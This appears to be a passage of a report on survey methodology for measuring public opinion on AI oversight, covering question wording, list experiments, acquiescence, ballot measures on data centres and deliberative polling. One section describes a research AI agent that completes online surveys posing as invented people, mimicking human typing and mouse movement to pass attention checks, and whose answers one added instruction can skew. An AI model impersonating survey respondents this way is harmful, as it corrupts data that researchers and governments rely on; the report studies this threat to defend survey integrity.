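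Support for a particular institution or policy, such as a new agency, state control or a ban, also changes with the alternatives offered. A government that cites a percentage for any of them should therefore say what else respondents could have chosen.

### What opponents can achieve by drafting together

Joint drafting works well for removing faults that one side can see and the other would rather leave in. Someone in Ball's position can strike out a loaded word, insist on mentioning a new regulator and make sure the question presents the arguments opponents really use. If the Chamber had drafted its question with Wiener, he would surely have objected to its mention of fines on small start-ups. A joint poll also makes it harder for the losing side to dismiss the result.

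But one critic can't represent all of them. The question with Ball's name on it included warnings about concentrated power and open-source AI, while the Chamber worried about jobs and investment. Neither concern appeared in the question that produced 62%. Voters might have found those concerns more persuasive than an argument about open-source software, which many people have never knowingly used.

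Two experts can also agree on a question that most respondents don't understand. The experts can't give respondents opinions they don't have, and Battiston and colleagues' experiment shows that even a balanced statement of the arguments can move the result. Even when both sides control the questions, one side can still pick the most flattering number for the press release.

In a better design, each side would write its own version in addition to the joint one, and each respondent would see one of the three at random. Both sides would first have to agree on a factual description of the policy, so that only the arguments and the choice of words differed. With 1,500 respondents, 500 would see each version, and the margin of error would be about 4.4 points for each version and about 6 points for the difference between any two. That is precise enough to detect a gap even a quarter as large as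 the one over SB 1047. If a majority supported the policy in all three versions, including the one its opponents wrote, neither side could easily blame the wording.

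## Do respondents say what they think?

Even when a question is worded fairly, the answer may not match the respondent's view. People may say what sounds acceptable, agree with a statement out of habit, or give the answer they hope will influence the decision. Some answers to online surveys may also come from bots.

### Hiding the answer in a list

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether it is honest. To measure social desirability bias, researchers compare answers to a direct question with answers to a version that hides what each person said. Political scientists mostly use the list experiment, which Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, illustrate with a survey on vote buying after Kenya's 2007 election:

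1. The researchers divided respondents into groups at random.
2. One group heard four harmless statements, such as that politicians had put up posters nearby, and said how many were true for them, but not which.
3. The other groups heard the same four statements plus a sensitive one. In one group it was that a party or politician had given them money, and in another that such money had decided their vote.
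4. The groups should be alike on average, so any difference in the average count comes from the extra statement.

| Statements heard | One true | Two true | Three true | Four true | Five true | Average number true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmless ones | 46.6% | 37.8% | 11.6% | 4.0% | | 1.73 |
| Plus "received money" | 36.0% | 42.9% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| Plus "money decided my vote" | 37.8% | 35.9% | 19.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 1.96 |

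The estimated share who received money is 20% (1.93 − 1.73 = 0.20), and the estimated share whose vote it decided is 23%. When asked directly, a similar share said they had received money, but a clearly smaller share said it had influenced them. Kenyans were apparently willing to admit that they took the money, but not that it influenced their vote.

The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is imprecision. Money can't have decided more people's votes than the number of people who received it, so the 20% and 23% can't both be right. Each has a margin of error of about 10 points. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically needs 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, according to the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment gets closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points.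 The method also fails to protect people who answer "five", because that answer reveals that everything on the list is true of them.

Blair and colleagues pooled 264 list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions is usually under 10 points. Direct questions overstated support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 points, the largest bias, and understated vote buying by 8.4 points. There was no clear bias for racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice, where many researchers expected people to lie. But list experiments are so noisy that these results mostly rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points, not smaller ones.

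Another test is to compare polls with real votes. *Findings from a Decade of Polling on Ballot Measures* (Egan, 2010) compared 167 polls with the results of US state votes on the legal status of same-sex couples, nearly all on banning same-sex marriage. Polls typically understated support for a ban by about 7 points, and many people suspected that voters were hiding their disapproval of gay couples. If so, the error should have been larger in states with more openly gay people, in later years as tolerance spread, and when a human rather than a recorded voice asked the questions. Egan found none of these patterns, and the error shrank over time. The polls measured opposition to the bans accurately, so the missing supporters may have been among the undecided, but Egan leaves the cause open. An inaccurate poll is therefore weak evidence that respondents lied.

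### Do conjoint experiments help?

Conjoint experiments might reduce the bias because respondents can attribute their choice of a proposal to one of its other features. In *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2022) studied choices about environmental conservation and candidates for Congress. They compared an ordinary conjoint experiment with one in which the two options differed only in the sensitive feature, which made the choice much harder to excuse. The ordinary design seemed to reduce the bias by about two-thirds of the feature's measured effect (about 8 points for a feature with a 12-point effect). Horiuchi and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it depended somewhat on the statistical model.

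*Social desirability bias in candidate conjoint experiments* is less encouraging. It reports a test of six conjoint designs that differed substantially in how aware they made respondents of the sensitive features. These differences had no detectable effect on respondents' priorities. Either there was little bias to remove, or hiding the features didn't remove it.

Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals for AI rules had only three features, which makes it harder for respondents to hide the reason for their choice than a long description would. Someone who wanted to look responsible could easily have noticed that one proposal mentioned people's safety and the other didn't.

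### Is AI oversight a sensitive topic?

Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport on sensitive topics only when four conditions hold:

- They have an audience in mind, which could be an interviewer, an employer, the state or even themselves.
- They think this audience could find out or guess their answer.
- They think they know which answer it prefers.
- They expect some cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or prison, if they answer differently.

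Most members of the public who answer online polls about AI auditors don't seem to meet these conditions. There is no interviewer, few people know what their neighbours think of auditors, and nobody will punish them for the wrong answer. Some may still want to think of themselves as people who put safety first. Social desirability could therefore add a few points to support for safety, but it is unlikely to have created the large majorities in American polls.

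An engineer at an AI company could easily meet all four. The employer has an interest in the answer, may be able to identify the engineer from a job title, and controls pay and promotion. Colleagues may prefer a different answer from the one managers want, so the direction of the bias is unclear. A list experiment would protect the engineer, but with 500 respondents and typical lists its margin of error would be about 16 points, compared with about 4 for a direct question. An anonymous questionnaire that is run by an outside body and never records names or job titles would probably work better.

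Elected officials have voters, party leaders and donors to worry about, although a confidential survey removes much of the risk.

The case for caution is strongest in China, where Lundgren and Tallberg found a 10.5-point preference for government over technology firms. Suppose that 14% of respondents there always chose government because it felt safer, in line with the average overstatement of support for authoritarian regimes, and that the rest had no preference. Government would then win 57% of the pairs in which only one proposal relied on it, a lead of 14 points. Only four in every seven pairs were like this, so the overall gap would be about 8 points (14 × 4/7), most of the gap they found. Choosing who writes AI rules is much less sensitive than approving of the president, so the real bias is probably smaller. But the Chinese figure should still count as weaker evidence than the German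 or British one.

### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. It matters for some of the most striking figures on AI oversight. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked US likely voters whether they agreed with three statements:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% |
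| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% | 10% |

Agreeing with any of the three statements means wanting more control, so someone who agrees with everything counts as a supporter. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a person who considers the risk serious but would rather leave it to a regulator cannot answer accurately.

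To measure automatic agreement, the institute could ask another random group whether companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can demonstrate control. If nobody agrees automatically, about 8% should agree, matching the share that disagreed with the original statement. If 28% agree, the extra 20 points come from people who would agree with either version, and real support for waiting is about 62% rather than 82%. This assumes that the two statements are exact opposites and that the same people would be unsure about both. Real support would fall below half of the sample only if automatic agreement accounted for more than 32 of the 82 points.

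A forced choice between the two positions is simpler, since there is no statement to agree with. Some people pick whichever option comes first, so the order has to be randomized. Support was lower, at 62% to 78%, in the survey's forced choices on other oversight questions, but those questions also involved more demanding measures, such as required government review. Hardly anyone objects to an off switch when the question doesn't specify who would control it, and the institute acknowledges that it didn't specify a mechanism. Shutting down a model could mean disabling the chips it runs on, blocking users' access or cutting the power to a data centre, and a different party would control each of these.

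*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* provides a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. CivicPulse surveyed random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and 524 responded in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both years, 64% agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. Only 24% agreed that a universal basic income would benefit the country, so at most about 24% can have been agreeing with every statement. If all of that 24% were excluded, supporters of regulation would still outnumber opponents by 40% to 16%.

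Acquiescence can't easily explain the change between the two years either. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% before the release of ChatGPT to 74% after it, and there is no reason to expect that officials became so much more agreeable. The increase was larger among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%). Because the samples were separate, they can't show that any particular official changed their mind. But the party mix doesn't explain the rise, since the share of Republicans was slightly higher in 2023, which would have lowered support.

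### Answering to influence the result

The local officials had little reason to answer strategically, because 57% thought their governments were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. About half also admitted that they didn't feel informed enough to make such decisions, even though saying so could make them look bad. But the same facts make their answers a weaker guide to how AI oversight should work.

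People who know more about AI oversight often have more at stake in it. A company that expects to pay for audits has a reason to overstate their cost, and an auditing firm that wants the work has a reason to overstate how many audits it could do. A civil servant might praise the design that gives their own department more staff. None of them has to lie, because they can mention only the facts that help them.

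What people say is usually stronger evidence when it goes against their interest. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company could get ready for audits within six months. The company doesn't want audits, so it would say "impossible" 80% of the time even if it could get ready, and 95% of the time if it couldn't. Hearing "impossible" raises the regulator's estimate that the company can't get ready only from 50% to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)). But if the company says it could get ready, the chance that it can rises to 80% (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05)).

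Regulators can also make strategic answers less rewarding by using the median, or middle answer, instead of the average. Suppose five organisations rate how strict audits should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The average is 6.2 and the median is 6. If the organisation that wants 3 says 0 instead, the average falls to 5.6 but the median stays at 6. Better still, regulators can ask for things that someone can check, such as how many staff worked on the last audit and how long it took.

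The people asking the questions may also act strategically. Tahaei and colleagues cite a critique of how commercial AI labs consult the public, which found that the labs often put business interests ahead of society's needs and weren't clear about their methods.

Even so, interviews can reveal things that polls can't, especially reasons and practical obstacles. An engineer might explain that an outside auditor couldn't test a model properly without access that the company's security rules forbid. An auditor might say that a three-week deadline leaves time to read the company's own test results but not to repeat the tests. Polls are unlikely to offer either answer as an option. If a company objects to audits, the interviewer can also ask what change would make them acceptable. A company that can't name one may be opposed to audits in general.

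Counts from interviews depend on whom the researcher invited. Suppose a quarter of company staff and all other interviewees support an agency that appoints auditors. A researcher who interviews 8 company staff and 12 others will find that 14 of 20, or 70%, are in favour. With 16 company staff and 4 others, the figure would be 40%, although nobody's opinion has changed. If 6 of 20 interviewees mention the security rules, the other 14 don't necessarily disagree with them, since they may have thought the rules too obvious to mention.

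### Is a person answering?

Researchers may never learn who answered an online survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent that Westwood built to complete surveys by itself. A prompt of about 500 words gives the agent an invented person's age, education, income and other traits, and it keeps track of its earlier answers so that later ones are consistent. It also imitates human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots. When given tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, it nearly always declined.

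A single added instruction could also bias the agent's answers. The agent named China as America's main military rival 86% of the time, but this fell to 12% when Westwood told it never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

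Most results on AI oversight are harder to overturn because the margins are wider. The AI Policy Institute's 1,007 respondents preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Ignoring the weighting of the sample, it would take about 430 fake answers to produce a tie. But about 90 would erase the lead of regulated data centres over a ban (47% to 38%). The institute recruits from online panels that anyone can join, and gives less weight to people who fail attention checks, which wouldn't stop an agent like Westwood's. YouGov repeated some of the questions for the institute and got similar results, but that was in 2023.

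Agents could also distort results without anyone telling them to. Westwood's agent refused to endorse some statements on a scale measuring desire for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. If agents also avoid disreputable answers to questions about AI, they will add their own social desirability bias.

### How common are fake respondents?

Agents can answer surveys, but that doesn't mean many do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent in a well-run panel also needs a believable account history and has to get past checks for devices and coordinated behaviour. Westwood didn't test whether the agent could do this, and withheld its code, so others can't repeat the work. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents, and another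 used to advise the company.

Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 ways. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers' detection tool flagged about 16% of the 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, but under 1% of the other 4,800. The flagged responses probably came from older, cruder bots, because they were mostly poor, while AI agents that the team tested on the same survey did better than humans.

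In a trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed and none of the 124 that humans completed. But a tool that wrongly flags 1% of humans would still have a 29% chance of flagging none of 124, so the responses flagged outside Mechanical Turk could all have come from people. The tool might also miss agents built to evade it. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't made the tool available to them.

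In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran their own detection tests on seven platforms. The results varied widely, so an average across platforms is a poor guide to any one survey. Other supposed signs of bots have proved unreliable. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* acknowledges that unusual response times in one dataset, which its authors had taken as a possible sign of bots, didn't establish that there were any.

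Dishonest people may be a bigger problem than AI agents for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, in which people pretend to live in other countries and sell worker accounts on Facebook. Checking identities helps against both this fraud and AI agents. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company verifies identity documents and in February 2026 added checks for non-human behaviour across every question. Neither measure stops a verified person from letting an AI answer. Westwood thinks surveys that recruit people at random from postal addresses are probably immune to invented respondents, so a government that plans to rely on a close result could repeat the main questions on such a sample.

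Real people also get help from chatbots, especially when they have to write. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but a chatbot can easily supply an opinion along with the wording. This is a problem for research on AI oversight, where open-ended questions are the cheapest way to learn people's reasons. A respondent who has never thought about independent auditors may submit an answer praising them, with reasons generated by a model from one of the companies the auditors would check.

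## Do stated preferences predict real choices?

Even honest answers can show hypothetical bias, because people may choose differently when they actually have to give something up. Economists have studied this problem most closely in surveys about the environment, whose answers can affect how much an oil company has to pay for a spill.

### What people say they would pay

A court can estimate what an oil spill cost fishermen from the price of the fish they failed to catch. But many people also value a clean coast they will never visit, and no market sets a price for that. Economists therefore describe a programme that would prevent such damage and ask people what they would pay for it, a method called contingent valuation. In the early 1990s the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had to decide whether these answers were reliable enough to use in damage claims, so it asked a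 panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

The *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes several reasons to doubt that stated preferences predict real choices. In one experiment, researchers asked some people whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and gave others the chance to donate. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, though those who agreed offered similar amounts in both groups. In another study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Some critics concluded that respondents were expressing the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause.

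Answers about AI oversight could have the same fault. Someone who would pay $5 a month for an agency that tests five AI models might offer the same for one that tests five hundred. Researchers could check this by asking different groups what they would pay for agencies that test different numbers of models.

The panel still thought careful surveys could give courts a starting point. It recommended asking people to vote in an imaginary referendum on whether to pay a stated amount, rather than asking them to name a sum. People asked to name a sum can exaggerate to make a point, but someone who wouldn't pay the stated amount has no strategic reason to vote yes. Most polls on AI oversight don't include a price.

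Murphy, Allen and colleagues later measured the size of the bias in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, which pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies. Hypothetical payments were 2.6 times the real ones on average, but a few huge ratios, including one of 25, pulled this figure up. The median was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people who said they would pay $27 paid about $20. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* puts the average bias at 21%, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports that hypothetical payments averaged 3.2 times the real ones. With estimates this far apart, there is no standard discount that a government could apply to a poll on AI.

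Respondents seem to answer more accurately when they think their answers will count. Voters in Middleborough, Massachusetts, held a binding referendum on a property tax surcharge to pay for conservation. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, put the same choice to local voters in a survey, and most of them didn't know about the real vote. The survey understated support for the tax, so hypothetical answers aren't always too generous. But there was no gap among respondents who believed that their answers could affect policy. (These people may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as trusting the town more.)

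Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, found something similar in experiments with advisory votes, which are closer to a government survey. Only participants who thought their advice didn't matter showed bias. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed 131 studies and concluded that the bias can be reduced by making answers count, warning people about the bias beforehand, or asking them afterwards how certain they are. A government surveying people about AI auditors could therefore first tell them which decision their answers will inform.

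### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Surveys about oversight rarely include questions about sums of money, so a more relevant test is whether the features that influence people in a survey experiment also influence them in a real vote.

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected that person by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. The survey described invented applicants using the same seven features as the leaflets. To match the real electorate, the main analysis covered only people who said they had voted in such referendums.

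In the real votes, an applicant's origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers tested five ways of presenting the applicants, and repeated one of them with students and university staff. The table shows how far each version's estimated effects were from those in the real votes, in percentage points.

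| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Two in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 |
| Two in short texts, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| One in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 |
| One in a short text, accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| Two in a table, choose one (students and staff) | 7 | 28 |

The best version, a conjoint experiment with pairs of applicants, reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even on such a sensitive subject. The single short text looked most like the real leaflet, but its respondents showed no clear penalty. Its average error was still only 4 points, because most of the other features hardly mattered in the real votes. A survey can therefore have a small average error and still miss what people care about most.

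Hainmueller and colleagues think the paired versions worked better because they made people pay attention. When respondents saw one applicant at a time, at least 70% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% in the best version.

Lundgren and Tallberg's main results on AI rules come from making people choose one proposal from each pair, as in the second row of the table. If their estimates had the same average error of 4 points, the 12-point gap in favour of safety would remain, but the 3-point gap in favour of government could easily be wrong. But part of the Swiss error was sampling noise, which is smaller in a survey of 14,000 people.

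Even the best Swiss version implied that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they rejected 37%. So an experiment might correctly show that people prefer independent auditors to company-picked ones, yet give a badly wrong estimate of how many would vote for a law requiring either.

Votes on an AI regulator would also be much harder to predict from a survey than votes on citizenship applications. The Swiss respondents had made such decisions before, and the survey gave them nearly all the information the leaflets gave real voters. Hardly anyone has voted on an AI regulator. A real vote would come with a campaign, party endorsements and a cost, and its effects might take years to appear. In most countries legislators would decide, so there might never be a public vote to compare with the survey.

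### Employers and data donors

Familiarity with a decision doesn't guarantee that stated preferences will predict it, either. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed.

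In reality, applicants with Turkish names were 7 points less likely to get an invitation than those with German names, but in the survey the difference was practically zero. Social desirability bias may not fully explain this gap, because the survey was also wrong about a less sensitive feature. Employers in the survey were 5 points less likely to invite college dropouts than applicants who had never gone to college, while in reality the dropouts did slightly better, if anything. Restricting the survey to people who took their time, or who were less inclined to give socially desirable answers, didn't make its results more accurate.

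Overall invitation rates were fairly similar, at 54% in real decisions and 59% in the survey. This is the reverse of the Swiss result, where the survey captured what influenced people's decisions but not how often they said no. Nobody can know in advance whether a new survey will get the overall rate right or the factors that influence people.

In a third test, reported in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) asked Hungarians how willing they would be to donate their social media data to researchers, and nine months later invited the same people to do it. Of 769 people, 62% consented and 21% donated. The correlation between stated willingness and behaviour was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stated willingness was linked more closely to people's attitudes, while donation was linked more closely to their demographic traits.

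Many participants gave up when they had to download their data and upload it again, so some of the gap reflects the effort required rather than insincerity. The same could happen with oversight that depends on people acting. Most workers might say they would report a dangerous AI system to a regulator, but far fewer might do so if they had to fill out a long form and risk their job.

### Polls and ballot measures

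Ballot measures show how large numbers of people vote on a policy they have already told pollsters about. In national polls, 80% to 90% of American voters favour background checks for all gun buyers. Moore's *National Polls, State Ballots Measure Different 'Public Opinions'* (2022) quotes figures for four states that voted on such checks. Researchers estimated the expected support in each state by adjusting national polls to its population.

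| State and year | Expected from polls | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2016 (ammunition) | 91% | 63% |
| Washington, 2014 | 81% | 59% |
| Nevada, 2016 | 86% | 50% |
| Maine, 2016 | 83% | 48% |

On average, support was 30 points lower in the vote. Part of the gap could come from the adjustment, but polls closer to the vote were also wrong about Maine. On election day, Fortune's *4 Gun Control Measures Are Expected to Pass on Tuesday* (2016) reported that polls showed gun measures passing that year in all four states voting on one.

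The political analyst Jonathan Robinson and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw made the same comparison for many other subjects, using state ballot measures since 1958. Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that they had found about 200 usable pairs of polls and votes, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between polled support and results. Polled support therefore accounts for between a third and a half of the variation in results (0.6² = 0.36 and 0.7² = 0.49).

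Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, reports that the polls had no overall bias towards liberals or conservatives. They overstated support for popular measures on both the left, such as gun control, and the right, such as parental consent for abortion. Some drop in support between the polls and the vote is inevitable, because the highest poll estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain Nevada's 36-point drop.

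One explanation for the gap between issue polls and ballot measure results is status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. People answering an ordinary poll say whether they like a policy, whereas voters decide whether to change the law. For *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates* (2023), Robinson, Warshaw and Sides surveyed about 6,000 people in 2022. Each person saw an ordinary question, a question that stressed the change, or language from a ballot measure. The researchers concluded that status quo bias probably explains some but not all of the gap, and that it didn't always work in the expected direction.

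Campaigns are another explanation. Jarvis (2013), in *Where Did They Go*, found that support for California's ballot measures almost always falls during the campaign. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) argues that this happens because arguments against a measure are more persuasive than arguments for it, not because uninformed voters start out leaning towards no.

*Polls vs. initiative results* (Mellman, 2022) adds legal language and party loyalty to the reasons why polls and ballot results differ. Mellman was the pollster for Nevada's background-check campaign, so he has some interest in defending polls, but his examples are specific. When his firm tested several drafts of ballot language for the same measure, support varied by 25 points. Opponents claimed that lending a gun to your niece on a hunting trip would become a crime. The measure exempted such cases, but it lost votes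 because of the claim. Republican leaders and gun groups also worked to make the vote a test of identity.

Defenders of polls reply that polls usually predict the winning side. Mellman points out that background checks won in three of the four states. *2023 ballot initiatives show value of policy polls for legislators* (Lewitus, 2023) cites an Ohio poll that found 58% support for an abortion rights measure a month before it passed with 57%. In Maine, 86% of voters backed a ban on foreign spending in elections, after a national survey had found 79% support.

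The Ohio poll is a weak test because it asked about the actual measure late in the campaign. Picking the winner is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Robinson told Grossmann that about 90% of the measures in his data had majority support in the polls. Someone who predicted that every measure would pass would therefore be right about as often as the polls.

These cases leave a wide range of possible results for AI. In the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, 78% of respondents supported government audits of AI programs. A ballot measure on audits would narrowly fail if that support fell as much as support for background checks did, but it would pass by a wide margin if support held up as well as it did for Ohio's abortion measure. The Maryland respondents had read arguments on both sides, which may make their support more likely to last than support in an ordinary poll.

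### How strongly people feel

Polls usually count a mild preference the same as a firm one. This difference in intensity could explain much of the gap between polls and votes. Robinson told Grossmann that most people who dropped their support when a question stressed the change had been unsure or only weakly in favour.

Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, suggests measuring how strongly people hold an opinion by asking how upset they would be if the government did the opposite of what they wanted. He tried this in a poll about expanding New York City's bicycle lanes. Two other polls had found overwhelming support for the lanes, with only 6% or 7% giving no opinion. But in Moore's poll, most people said they wouldn't be upset either way, and the rest split about evenly between supporters and opponents.

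Moore treats people who wouldn't be upset as having no opinion, which goes too far. Someone can prefer bicycle lanes but accept not getting them, or have stopped expecting the city to listen. Still, asking people whether they would be upset would be very useful for AI oversight. If 70% of people want a public agency to pick AI auditors but only 10% would be upset if companies picked them, a government has much more freedom than one would infer from the 70% alone.

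### Data centres on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election website Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 contests, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 46 wins out of 47. Neither explains the difference in totals, but judging by their categories, Lundry included four more moratoriums in Maine, one more ban and one more advisory vote. Restrictions lost the same contest in both counts.

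The restricting side usually won by a wide margin, taking 73% of about 260,000 votes overall and a median of 77% per contest. In 13 contests, a yes vote meant allowing or welcoming a data centre, and voters rejected it every time. Restrictions won whether they needed a yes or a no, so a habit of voting one way on ballot measures can't explain the results.

Unlike the polls on background checks, the earlier polls on data centres didn't overstate the winning side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center had found that summer that 61% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40% opposed data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in the state and 65% opposed them in their own town. Votes can look more lopsided than polls partly because polls include people who are undecided. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, for example, leaving out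 the undecided raises support for a ban over an unregulated data centre from 57% to 73%, which matches the overall vote exactly, though partly by luck. Status quo bias may also have made the vote more lopsided, because stopping a data centre keeps a town the way it is.

The wording of the ballot seems to have mattered too. Restrictions averaged 76% of the vote in measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in those that didn't. But the wording wasn't randomly assigned, and the measures without those words included five that only set procedures, such as zoning or a public vote on large developments. Those five averaged 51%, compared with 81% for advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres at all.

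The only measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. It was probably the closest thing on the ballot to an oversight procedure, and about 75% of voters rejected it. However, only 430 people voted, and the result doesn't show whether they considered the rule too strict, too weak or unclear, so it would be rash to conclude that people dislike independent reviews of AI.

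The towns were far from a random sample, because places where nobody objected had no reason to vote. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, residents gathered signatures for a vote after the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The 46 wins therefore overstate how often a typical town would refuse. Still, 76% of voters in national exit polls by NBC and CBS opposed a data centre in their community.

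People can also vote on a local data centre for reasons unrelated to who should check AI systems. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI. A voter might reject a data centre because of electricity bills without having any view on AI auditors, or welcome the construction jobs while still wanting strict audits.

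The landslides also don't show the issue's salience in other races, meaning how much it mattered to voters compared with their other concerns. A voter may firmly want independent AI auditors and still choose a candidate because of the cost of living, in which case a politician can ignore that preference at little risk.

How important an issue appears to voters depends heavily on the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, while about 90% said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. In the TrueDot survey, which OpenAI paid for, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote.

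TrueDot also tested whether the way it asked a question changed the answers. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. A poll that asks how much AI oversight matters to people's votes, without first asking whether it matters at all, would probably exaggerate its importance in the same way.

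## What changes when people learn and deliberate before answering?

Most people who answer a poll about AI auditors have never had a reason to think about them. Some researchers therefore teach a sample of the public about a policy before asking what they want. The University of Maryland's surveys do this with written briefings. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies add discussion and a chance to question experts.

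### From the lottery to the second survey

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s to find out what a population would think if it were well informed. According to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), this requires "good conditions", in which people in a diverse group hear both sides, learn about the issue and can change their minds, without inequalities distorting the discussion.

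Many deliberative polls now take place online. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, describe how they work:

1. Polling firms recruit people who resemble the population and pay them for their time.
2. Everyone answers a questionnaire, typically rating each proposal from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion".
3. A random draw decides who deliberates and who joins a control group.
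4. The deliberators receive a briefing paper with arguments for and against each proposal.
5. They meet by video in groups of 5 to 12. Software runs the queue of speakers and cuts each turn off at 45 seconds, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal.
6. Each group drafts and ranks questions, and a panel of experts answers them in a session for everyone.
7. Both the deliberators and the control group fill in the questionnaire again.

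The control group gets no briefing and has no discussions, so it shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. Suppose support for an AI agency rises from 60% to 74% among people who deliberate and from 61% to 65% in the control group. The effect of deliberating is then (74 − 60) − (65 − 61) = 10 points, rather than the 14 the organisers would have reported without a control group.

This correction matters because people change their answers even when nobody teaches them anything. Goyal and colleagues studied a 2022 forum on the metaverse, in which 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated and 6,101 served as controls. In the control group, the spread of opinion shrank on nearly all 71 questions, typically by about 7%. Without a control group, an organiser could easily have mistaken this narrowing for growing consensus.

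### Colorado's AI law

In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, describes applying the method to an actual AI law. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from an act that Colorado had passed the year before. The control groups had 273 and 67 members.

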